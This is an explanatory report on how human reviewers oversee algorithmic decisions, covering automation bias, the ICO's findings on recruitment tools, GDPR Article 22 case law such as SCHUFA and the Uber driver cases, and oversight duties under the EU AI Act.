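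Respondents made several requests about the screen. They wanted reviewers to be able to access, correct and delete data, which would solve the problem of the mistyped rent. They wanted the screen to show the reasoning behind an output and encourage reviewers to contribute their own views. They also asked designers to avoid anything that nudges reviewers into simply accepting the output. To keep the work from becoming routine, they suggested control questions and "mixed results", which presumably means varying the kinds of output a reviewer sees.

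Some respondents went further and argued that an algorithm should not give the reviewer a finished decision, and that the person should be involved earlier. The CAIDP, an American policy group that published its own response, similarly wrote that the algorithm's role must be "supportive - not decisive or controlling".

One respondent recommended a written escalation procedure, so that a reviewer who distrusts an output knows what to do next. Another suggestion was to let reviewers record disagreement with the algorithm, which would help outside supervisors reconstruct how a decision was made. Respondents also warned against holding individual reviewers responsible for errors that stem from broader choices. A reviewer's presence can make a system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account, which resembles Elish's "moral crumple zone".

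The summary does not name the respondents or give the number who supported each proposal. "Some respondents" could mean two or twenty, and people who answer a consultation usually have a strong interest in the subject. The answers are therefore useful for identifying problems and ideas, but not for estimating how common either is.

### How British employers described their reviews

Employers often describe their software as an aid to human decisions. The ICO compared such descriptions with other evidence in its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*. More than 30 employers spoke to the ICO voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. They used automated tools mostly to fill jobs that attract many applicants and to recruit graduates and others starting their careers. The tools scored CVs, written answers, interviews or behavioural games.

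In the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that most employers believed their tools only supported decisions. These employers generally required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select by hand who would advance. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. It concluded that many employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions without recognising it.

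In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open everyone's answers. Her training taught her to review all the scores, but she starts with the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red candidates' rejections as automated, even though the manager clicked the button. In another example, a recruiter weighs every candidate's score, answers and CV before deciding, which the ICO accepts as meaningful human involvement.

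The managers' habits are understandable given the number of applications. In another chapter, *Key findings*, the ICO gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 places. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 833 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work. The ICO found that the tension between efficiency and real review was strongest when employers were rejecting applicants.

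The graders in the workshops also wanted to check only part of the work, but some chose the students whom an error would hurt most. The hiring managers focused on candidates the software already favoured. An interview will probably expose a weak candidate with a green score, but a strong candidate with a red score never reaches that stage. If an employer can check only some scores more closely, more of that time should go to the red ones. This would make errors easier to find, but it would not meet the ICO's expectation of meaningful involvement for every candidate.

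The ICO did not conduct an audit or formal investigation, and it did not study outcomes, so it cannot say how many suitable people the managers rejected. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be unusually careful, or unusually confident in their procedures. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent reported automating rejections entirely, so they knew that people were not making these decisions. In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO called on businesses to check whether they had the right protections in place.

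### Requirements for intervening

Dutch respondents wanted reviewers to be able to do more than accept or reject an output. Thomas Herrmann develops this idea in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, a book chapter posted online in July 2026. He defines an intervention as a temporary change to an AI system's normal operation. He distinguishes six levels of intervention, ordered by how much planning they require. The examples in the table apply these levels to the invented benefits agency.

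| Level | What the reviewer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the output, at least for now | Sets a fraud flag aside until new documents arrive |
| 2 | Changes the decision in this case | Replaces the flag with a request for information |
| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for this case | Corrects the rent and runs the claim again |
| 4 | Tries out changes to see their effects | Tests which rent figure makes the flag disappear |
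| 5 | Changes how the system handles certain future cases | Suspends flags for rent rises until a faulty form is repaired |
| 6 | Takes account of connected cases | Holds several claims that depend on the same rent record |

Officer A can manage only the first level, and only by writing an essay. Officer B can also use the second and third.

Herrmann adds that the screen should make clear when an intervention starts and ends, and who is in control at each point. Reviewers should be able to reach the controls quickly and undo what they have done. The system should record interventions and their effects, ideally with a comment on the reasons. If reviewers keep making the same correction, the organisation should consider changing the system permanently. Herrmann also expects many employees to reject an output only if their organisation backs them.

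These requirements are sensible, but Herrmann takes them from general rules of interface design and from theories about how people work with technology, and he states that no one has derived them from empirical studies. He also derived the six levels by analysis. He knows of no complete intervention interface that researchers could study. Some of the levels may also have drawbacks. For example, an officer who changes a threshold for one claimant may treat her differently from another with the same facts.

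Herrmann thinks laboratory experiments would be difficult because interventions respond to rare problems that nobody can anticipate. But researchers could plan the problem themselves, as long as the reviewer doesn't expect it. For example, they could plant a mistyped rent in an ordinary queue and compare how often officers fix it with and without a button for correcting data. Testing the later levels would be harder, since their effects may take weeks to appear.

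### Comparing the wishes with measured effects

Graders, Dutch respondents and the CAIDP all asked for explanations. But in the MIT Solve experiment, screeners who saw the AI's written reasons overrode its bad rejections half as often as those who did not. Experiments offer some support for explanations that people can quickly check against the case. The request for access to data has better support. Allegheny County's call screeners could look up a family's records, and they often investigated reports that the faulty software had scored too low.

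*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* gives some support to the proposal to withhold a finished decision, since it found that recommendations shifted people's judgements without making them more accurate. Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities did no better on average, but the graders wanted confidence scores mainly for choosing what to check first. The scores could help with that, provided the AI is usually less confident when it is wrong.

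In *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026), a study of area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of papers for academic conferences, participants recommended a screen that would make them edit an AI-written summary before using it. They hoped this would encourage deliberation, and it might. But the writing task in *AI Watchdog* added no detectable protection, so the extra effort may not help.

Self-reports are good evidence of obstacles, workarounds and pressure. Researchers could not have learned from a click log that an exam-like layout revived old grading habits, or that a Polish trainer had warned advisers against correcting profiles. They also could not have learned from users' settings alone that many chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. Such admissions are fairly credible because they don't flatter the people who make them, whereas an employer's assurance that managers review every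 candidate needs more checking.

Even honest reviewers cannot report errors they never noticed. Few participants in the heart-sound experiment, for instance, mentioned without being asked that the AI was failing. Langer and colleagues recommend comparing different screens and combining interviews with measures such as how often people detect and override wrong outputs.

Without such measures, even an accurate account of reviewers' behaviour can be hard to interpret. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) describes a working system whose reviewers often split into those who used the AI willingly and those who became very cautious or critical whenever it made a mistake. The paper treats this caution mainly as an obstacle to adoption and recommends explaining the system's limits so that reviewers tolerate small errors. That may be right if the cautious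 reviewers were rejecting good advice, but if they were catching errors their colleagues missed, persuading them to relax would make the review worse.

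## When the law treats a reviewed decision as automated

The ICO counted some rejections of job applicants as automated even though a hiring manager had clicked the button. It relied on a legal test from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU. People have stronger rights against a decision if nobody took a real part in it, so a court may have to establish what a reviewer did before deciding which rules apply.

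### The threshold in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

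Under joint guidelines from Europe's data protection regulators, last revised in 2018, a decision can still count as "solely" automated when an employee presses a button at the end and the organisation says that a person decided. As the Dutch Data Protection Authority quotes the guidelines, an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". They also expect reviewers to consider all the relevant data. The guidelines require the reviewer to have both the authority and the competence to change the decision, as Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on Dutch case law.

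Formal authority is therefore necessary but not enough. Officer A has it and may well be competent, but she can confirm a flag without seeing any of the relevant data.

If a decision is solely automated, the organisation needs one of the three exceptions. It must also tell people that it makes such decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". If a reviewer took a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply, though the rest of the GDPR does. An organisation therefore has a reason to overstate its reviewers' influence.

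Metikoš objects to making the right to an explanation depend on this threshold, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in 2023. He thinks people should be able to learn how software worked when it played a crucial part in a decision that affected them, even if a person made the final decision. Austria's regulator took this broader view in 2020, when it granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

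### When a score is itself the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a decision involving two organisations. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

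If SCHUFA was right, nobody had to explain the score, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Article 22 sets three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score. The calculation was automated *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. On the third condition, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Since the score played a "determining role", calculating it was itself an automated decision. The judges said that treating the calculation as mere preparation would risk letting organisations get round Article 22.

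The Court of Justice also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person affected invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring therefore had to fall under one of the exceptions, even though another company had refused the loan.

The guidelines concern the quality of the review, but under *SCHUFA* a reviewed decision can also come under Article 22 if the outcome depends heavily on a score that someone else's software produced earlier. Even if a bank employee spends ten minutes on every application, the score may count as a decision in its own right if a low one nearly always leads to refusal.

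Overall override rates can hide this kind of dependence. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them with a low score. It refuses 196 of those, and 160 of the other 800 for reasons such as an unstable income. The bank could truthfully say that its staff departed from the score in 164 cases, or 16 per cent. But it refuses 98 per cent of the applicants with a low score, which is the figure that matches the German court's finding.

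Even a 98 per cent refusal rate doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals, because people with low scores often have other problems that a careful lender would notice. If staff who could not see the score would refuse 90 per cent of the same applicants, the score changes the outcome for about 8 in 100. If they would refuse only half, it changes the outcome for 48 in 100. The CJEU accepted the German court's finding and did not require such a comparison. A bank that wants to show its staff decide independently could make the comparison by hiding the score in a random sample of cases.

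### What Uber could not show

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that, according to Uber, software with dozens of rules detected signs of fraud and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to look at other facts besides the software's information. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

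The lower court accepted Uber's explanation as proof of "meaningful human intervention", but the appeal court disagreed for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that it had contacted these drivers or let them respond. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for drivers whom the Kraków risk team had spoken to before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently.

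Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account. The judges considered this enough to make real human involvement plausible, and that driver lost both the claim under Article 22 and the claim for information about the automated decision.

The two courts differed mainly over what counts as proof. The lower court accepted a description of the procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure had affected these particular decisions. A protocol can show that employees were allowed or even required to investigate, but it can't show that they did so.

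The case for giving an interview so much weight is less clear. A conversation can bring out facts that the software did not have, but an employee can also conduct one as a formality after making up her mind. A reviewer might also examine trip records thoroughly and reject a fraud signal without speaking to anybody. Uber might have had a better defence if it had shown how many signals its team dismissed and which records the two employees opened in each case.

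Having two reviewers does not settle whether a decision is automated either. Suppose each of them catches 30 per cent of wrong fraud signals. If they work separately and both must confirm a signal, a wrong one gets past them 49 per cent of the time. If the second reviewer sees the first one's confirmation and copies it, the figure is 70 per cent. The EDPS recommends that more than one person check high-stakes decisions "independently", and whether they can depends largely on what the screen shows them. An organisation that relies on a second reviewer should be able to show whether that person could see the first one's answer.

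The Dutch authority has since fined Uber nearly €825 million over the suspension and closure of drivers' accounts. CNIL's *Automated decisions*, a notice from the French regulator, which worked on the case, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. Uber disputes part of this, saying that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. That dispute is about whether anybody reviewed the cases at all, while the drivers' lawsuit was about whether the review was real.

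### The Dutch authority's questions about screens

Lawsuits expose bad reviews only after they have done harm, so the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to set out in advance what a real review needs. It published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. In its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the authority warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect an employee's decision. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final text covers clear interfaces, data in context, manageable workloads and the monitoring of override rates. The consultation draft of March 2025 contains detailed questions for organisations, several of which apply directly to the two officers' screens.

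| Subject of the draft's questions | Officer A's screen | Officer B's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Red banner that suggests fraud | No banner |
| Amount of data | File hidden behind a link | Twelve months of rent payments |
| Context | "High risk" without reasons | Score with the factors that raised it |
| Order | Conclusion first | File first, score after his own view |
| Options | Confirm or reject | Also correct the entry or write to the claimant |
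| Routine | Next case loads after she confirms | He opens the next case himself |

The authority stresses that the circumstances of each case are decisive, so the draft is not a checklist. A red banner would not by itself turn a reviewed decision into an automated one. If Officer A had the file in front of her and plenty of time, she could still do a real review even if the colour influenced her.

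Some of these features are more relevant to the legal test than others. Hiding the file matters a great deal because, under the guidelines, a reviewer should consider all the relevant data. The choice of options matters because a reviewer who cannot carry out a different decision has little influence over the outcome. Colour and order are less direct evidence. They may sway a reviewer, but so may a colleague's opinion or a well-written application, and Article 22 does not require people to decide free from influence.

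The draft also includes questions about when the reviewer enters the process. The authority contrasts an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" with one that supplies information that a person uses to draw a conclusion. If an employee only checks a finished label and cannot tell how the algorithm reached it, the algorithm has in effect already made the decision. However, the authority accepts that a thorough analysis at that stage can still be meaningful.

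Reviewers can fall into a routine when every case carries the same kind of score, so the authority suggests more specific outputs. Software could give separate risk scores for theft, burglary and vandalism instead of one general score, so that the reviewer has to think about what each one means. The draft also cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they don't adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

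### Missing evidence at the Dutch tax administration

The authority applied similar standards to the Dutch tax administration, which uses software to select tax returns and benefit applications for closer checks. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) had advised the government on when such selection is lawful. It counted almost any choice by a system as a decision if the choice had consequences for an individual, so the important point was whether an official stepped in before a selected person felt any serious consequences.

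To do this properly, the official has to understand how the selection process works and how it shapes the final decision. The organisation must be able to account for this, so that the person selected can defend themselves in court. Not every selection needs such a review. The authority considers that an ordinary, light check does not normally affect somebody significantly, even if it takes up their time. This changes if the software automatically stores the risk label or shares it for other uses, because the label can then affect decisions about the person that the official never sees.

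In March 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked the tax administration about its selection tools. The answers led to the authority's *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter of 8 August to the responsible minister. The tax administration was using more than 100 tools. For over half of them, it had justified the selection criteria by general experience or had not documented its reasons. In some cases no human intervened, or the tax administration did not know whether one did.

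The finance ministry summarised the problem the following month in an internal memo, *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). Meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or the tax administration had not yet been able to show that it did. The authority could not establish from the available information whether the tax administration complied with Article 22. It asked for a plan by 1 December 2025 to test all the tools against the law.

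This did not establish that the tax administration had broken Article 22. Some of its tools may trigger only light checks, which need no prior human review, and some officials may have reviewed cases carefully without recording it. But the GDPR requires an organisation to demonstrate that it follows the data protection principles, so a lack of records is itself a problem. Uber had lost its case for a similar reason.

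### The British test

Since 5 February 2026, the UK's amended *Data Protection Act 2018* has defined a decision by the police or another law enforcement body as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) gives the same test for other organisations, under Article 22A of the UK GDPR.

Anyone applying the Act's test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. This resembles the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, where heavy reliance on a score made the score itself a decision, but the British Act treats such reliance as one factor in judging whether the person's involvement was meaningful. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case have or lack meaningful human involvement. These could rule out token reviews, or accept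 reviews that a court might have considered inadequate.

The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that the draft requires human involvement to be active rather than tokenistic. Reviewers should be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. An engineer's work on the software doesn't count as involvement, because it happens before any real decision and can't directly influence a particular outcome. If it did count, almost no decision would be automated, since people design all of these systems.

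Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. The ICO describes the reform as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation may generally let software make significant decisions, with tighter limits when the decisions involve sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

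That makes the quality of the later review more important. Suppose a claimant contests an automated refusal, and the agency sends the case to an officer who sees the same red banner, with the file behind the same link. The claimant gets a human response but has little chance of a different result. The Dutch Data Protection Authority notes that its questions are also relevant to human review that happens after the software has made a decision.

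### California's definition and a proposed change in the EU

California's privacy regulator completed rules in 2025 that define human involvement by three requirements. The person must know how to interpret and use the software's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that use such software for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Businesses whose reviewers do not meet the definition must give people notice and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out.

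This definition is easier to apply than "meaningful" because it describes what the reviewer has to do. The requirement to analyse other information is especially useful, because a reviewer who looks only at the score has nothing to test it against, even if she understands it perfectly and has full authority.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that it presents solely automated decisions as permitted under listed conditions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. Under the proposal, such a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would make it easier for a lender to justify automated decisions. But the proposal keeps the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so courts would still have to distinguish real reviews from token ones.

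### Applying the tests to the two officers

Suppose the benefits agency stops a claimant's payments whenever an officer upholds a fraud flag, which is plainly a significant effect. Officer A sees the red banner and presses Enter after four seconds without opening the file. A European court would probably treat this as a solely automated decision. She had the authority to reject the flag, but she considered none of the evidence, and nothing suggests that she influenced the outcome. The British test should give the same result. California's rules cover businesses, not public agencies, but a lender's reviewer who used the same screen in the same way would fail the requirement to analyse other information.

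On another day, Officer A suspects a typing error. She opens the file, telephones the claimant and writes the essay required to reject the flag. Her involvement in that decision is real even though the screen is the same, and it would also be real if she investigated just as carefully and then upheld the flag. A bad screen makes token reviews more likely, but it does not prove that a particular review was token.

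Whether the law treats Officer B's decisions as automated also depends on how he uses his screen. If he enters "unsure" for every claim within two seconds and then upholds every flag, he has not reviewed anything. If he reads the rent history and records a view, the agency can point to the data he saw, the judgement he formed and the options he had. Suppose he disagrees with the flag in 30 of 100 cases before seeing the score, and rejects it in 20 of those afterwards. That would be strong evidence that his review can change the outcome.

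If the agency's officers upheld 98 per cent of flags, a claimant could still use *SCHUFA* to argue that the flag itself was the decision, however good Officer B's screen was. The agency could reply that the flags were nearly always right and that its officers would have reached the same conclusions without them. It would need to support this with cases that officers had judged without seeing the flag.

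### Facts that can serve as proof

A claimant usually sees only the final letter, while the agency controls the screens and logs. The agency can therefore prove much more easily how a decision was made, if it has kept the right records.

| Record | What it can help to show | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dated copies of the screen | What the reviewer could see and do | What she looked at |
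| Log of files opened | Whether she consulted the evidence | Whether she understood it |
| Review time | That she was too quick to have read the file | That a long review was careful |
| Overrides | That reviewers sometimes change outcomes | That they had good reasons |
| First judgements | Whether she formed a view before seeing the output | Whether that view was right |
| Planted errors | Whether reviewers notice wrong outputs | Whether one claimant got a real review |

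Copies of the screen are easy to forget, but they matter because software changes often. A claimant who challenges a decision from March needs to know what the officer saw in March. If the agency moved the file behind a link in February and restored it in June, a screenshot taken at a later hearing would be misleading, because it would not show that the officer had to click a link to see the file.

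The EDPS includes several of these records in its checklist for EU institutions. It suggests measuring operators' average reaction time, recording and analysing every override, and documenting how accurately and quickly operators respond to planted anomalies. It also recommends auditing a sample of decision logs, for example 10 per cent, that includes both positive and negative outcomes. If an agency makes 10,000 decisions and 100 of them are overrides, a random 10 per cent sample would contain only about 10 overrides, too few to learn much about why officers reject flags. The agency would do better to examine all 100, along with 900 randomly chosen confirmations.

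General figures can describe a system without proving anything about a particular case. If officers open the file in 90 per cent of cases, one claimant in ten still gets a decision from an officer who didn't open it. The Amsterdam court looked at each driver separately and reached a different result for the one Uber had interviewed. An agency that keeps only monthly averages could not defend an individual decision with evidence about that case.

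Organisations could also manufacture favourable statistics. A manager who told every officer to reject 5 per cent of flags would produce a respectable override rate without any independent judgement, as Officer C's random rejections did. Records are more convincing when they fit together, for instance when they show that an officer opened the rent history, corrected the mistyped entry and gave the error as the reason for rejecting the flag.

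This kind of evidence matters less where courts review only the final reasons. In the Canadian cases about Chinook, judges mostly considered whether an officer's reasons fitted the applicant's evidence. Under Article 22, a decision can have good reasons and still be unlawful because no person took a real part in it.

### Unsettled questions

Nobody has settled how heavily people must rely on a score before the score itself counts as a decision. "Almost all cases" was enough in *SCHUFA*, but a bank that refuses 80 per cent of applicants with a low score cannot tell from the judgment whether its scores count as decisions. How the ruling applies within a single organisation is also uncertain. The CJEU was concerned about a gap in legal protection that arises when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. That concern is weaker for a benefits agency that runs its own software, because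 the agency can explain both steps, but its officers may rely on the score just as heavily.

It is also often unclear whether a decision's effects are significant. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens said in its 2025 press release that its guidance on human intervention does not cover when an outcome counts as a decision or when it affects somebody significantly. In the draft that Inside Privacy describes, the ICO accepts that the same decision, such as freezing a bank account, may affect some people significantly but not others. It encourages organisations to apply the safeguards to everybody unless they can reliably tell the two groups apart.

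The courts have also said little about reviewers who try hard and still follow the software. Many physicians in the heart-sound experiment, for example, followed the AI after it had stopped working. Their involvement would probably satisfy the European, British and Californian tests, because they considered the evidence and could change the result. Those tests establish only whether a person took part in the decision, so an organisation could meet all of them with reviewers who miss most of the software's mistakes.

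## Legal duties to design for oversight, and who answers for errors

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns how an organisation made a decision. The EU's AI Act sets duties earlier, when a company designs a system and when an organisation starts to use it. The Act calls the body that develops an AI system the *provider* and the body that uses it the *deployer*. If a software company sold the benefits agency its fraud tool, the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

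### What providers must design

The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, covers high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. It requires providers to design these systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, even when people misuse the system in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. A provider can easily foresee that an officer with 60 cases a day will confirm some flags without reading the files. It could therefore hardly defend Officer A's screen by pointing to a manual that tells her to read every file.

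The system must enable reviewers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What reviewers must be able to do | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | An officer notices a sudden run of flags for rent rises |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that a red banner may sway her |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what a score of 0.5 means |
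| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She rejects a flag, or restores payments that a colleague wrongly stopped |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure | She halts new flags until somebody repairs a faulty form |

Officer A has the power to reject a flag, but Article 14 sets no limit on how much work a rejection may take. A court could decide that she still has this power despite the essay requirement, or that the system does not "enable" an officer to reject a flag if the essay takes longer than she has for the whole case.

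A stop button is useful only when somebody realises that the whole system is failing. The call screeners in Allegheny County apparently never discovered the fault behind the wrong scores, so they would have had no reason to press one. The provider also has to work out what a "safe state" means. For a fraud tool, it presumably means that claimants keep receiving their money while the software is off.

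The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising people at a distance by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. An inspector could check much of this from a log. But the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those fields could lead to someone's arrest or removal from the country.

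### What deployers must do

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read this together with Article 14 and conclude that deployers, too, should make reviewers aware of automation bias, as far as the deployers control its causes.

As adopted in 2024, Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They may organise their own staff and resources for oversight. No rule limits how many cases an officer may receive in a day, although an agency that left her no time to read the files would struggle to show that it had given her the necessary support. The six-month minimum is short enough that a claimant who challenges a decision after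 eight months may find that the agency has lawfully deleted the record of what the officer opened, unless another law required the agency to keep it.

### Postponed dates and an unfinished standard

None of these duties applies yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), a regulation that amends the Act, postponed them shortly before most were due to start in August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and public benefits. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which lists EU product safety laws. Until the relevant date, no regulator can fine a provider under Article 14 for a screen like Officer A's.

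European standards bodies are using the time to turn the Act's general wording into technical requirements. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The first AI Act standard to be published was EN 18286. It covers providers' quality management, according to CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

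The draft goes into more detail than the Act. Its table of contents, from DIN, lists separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and others on reaction times, overload, testing for automation bias, and keeping reviewers of biometric matches independent of one another. What the draft requires of providers will depend greatly on how demanding the bias test turns out to be. A provider might have to measure how many wrong outputs reviewers catch, or might only have to ask a few reviewers whether they understood a warning.

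BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing, describes the draft as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so an agency that sets its officers' workload is not its main audience. The draft may also become a standard without much further debate. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies responsible, decided that some AI standards could skip the final vote after a positive consultation, with any comments dealt with in the next version. This gets standards to providers sooner, but a weak clause could stay in force until that version appears.

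### Why awareness is hard to enforce

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act names. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name one. They object that Article 14 makes the provider responsible for awareness of a bias that occurs in the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the interface and instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also contribute to the bias. For example, the software company can remove Officer A's red banner but can't reduce her workload of 60 cases a day.

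Knowing about a bias does not ensure that a reviewer will resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will read the duty as requiring only a warning to reviewers that they may rely on the software too much. Officer A could read such a warning every morning and still confirm every flag. The Pakistani physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had training in AI, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the narrow reading because Article 14 requires effective oversight, which they think obliges providers to check whether their measures work.

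Proving a breach would be difficult because a court usually examines only one or a few decisions, and no one can tell from a single wrong confirmation whether automation bias caused it. Researchers detect the bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and recreating an agency's work that way for a lawsuit would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions given to reviewers and the time stamps on their decisions.

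The right answer may be in dispute. In an example from Langer and colleagues, a provider of hiring software treats a selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test, but one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer might reasonably attribute such a small difference to chance, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold. If she accepts the selection, a court cannot tell from the 80 per cent rule whether she was biased towards the software.

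These objections are strong against the awareness clause but weaker against the rest of Article 14. An inspector can establish that confirming takes one keystroke and rejecting takes 300 words without knowing what Officer A was thinking. Tests with planted errors could show that officers who use a certain screen miss most wrong flags, even if the tests could not explain any one decision. That would often be enough for a regulator, which has to judge the system. A claimant who wants compensation has to prove what went wrong in one case, which is harder.

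Laux and Ruschemeier also warn against overcorrection. A provider that worries only about automation bias might design an interface that casts so much doubt on the system's outputs that reviewers reject good ones. The deployer and the people affected would then suffer the consequences of those errors. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias, and that these standards ideally bind deployers as well as providers.

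Such a clause would keep the standards up to date, but it would often not tell designers what to do, because experiments disagree on questions such as whether a reviewer should see the case or the AI's answer first. Testing each screen with the people who will use it would be more useful. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that such testing could be the "gold standard", though they expect legislators and standards bodies to be reluctant to require it everywhere.

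Article 6(3) exempts certain systems from the high-risk class, and so from these duties. They include some that are not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment "without proper human review". Providers decide whether their own systems qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a tool meant only to support a person can still sway that person's judgement, and they want providers to consider automation bias before claiming the exemption. The fraud tool would probably not qualify, because the Act always treats listed systems that profile individuals as high-risk.

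### The European supervisor's advice

The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) covers both sides of this divided responsibility. It offers no legal interpretation, so its recommendations are not binding, but they are more specific than Article 14. It notes that even screen colours can make an operator accept a decision too hastily. It recommends interfaces that encourage critical thinking, give people enough time to react, avoid excessive information, and use simple language without oversimplifying.

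The EDPS also wants regular external audits of the people as well as the software. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. As with any agreement rate, this could reflect good recommendations or poor review. Airport security offers a more informative model, in which software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. Like planted errors, the fictional threats test the reviewer, and the immediate feedback also trains her.

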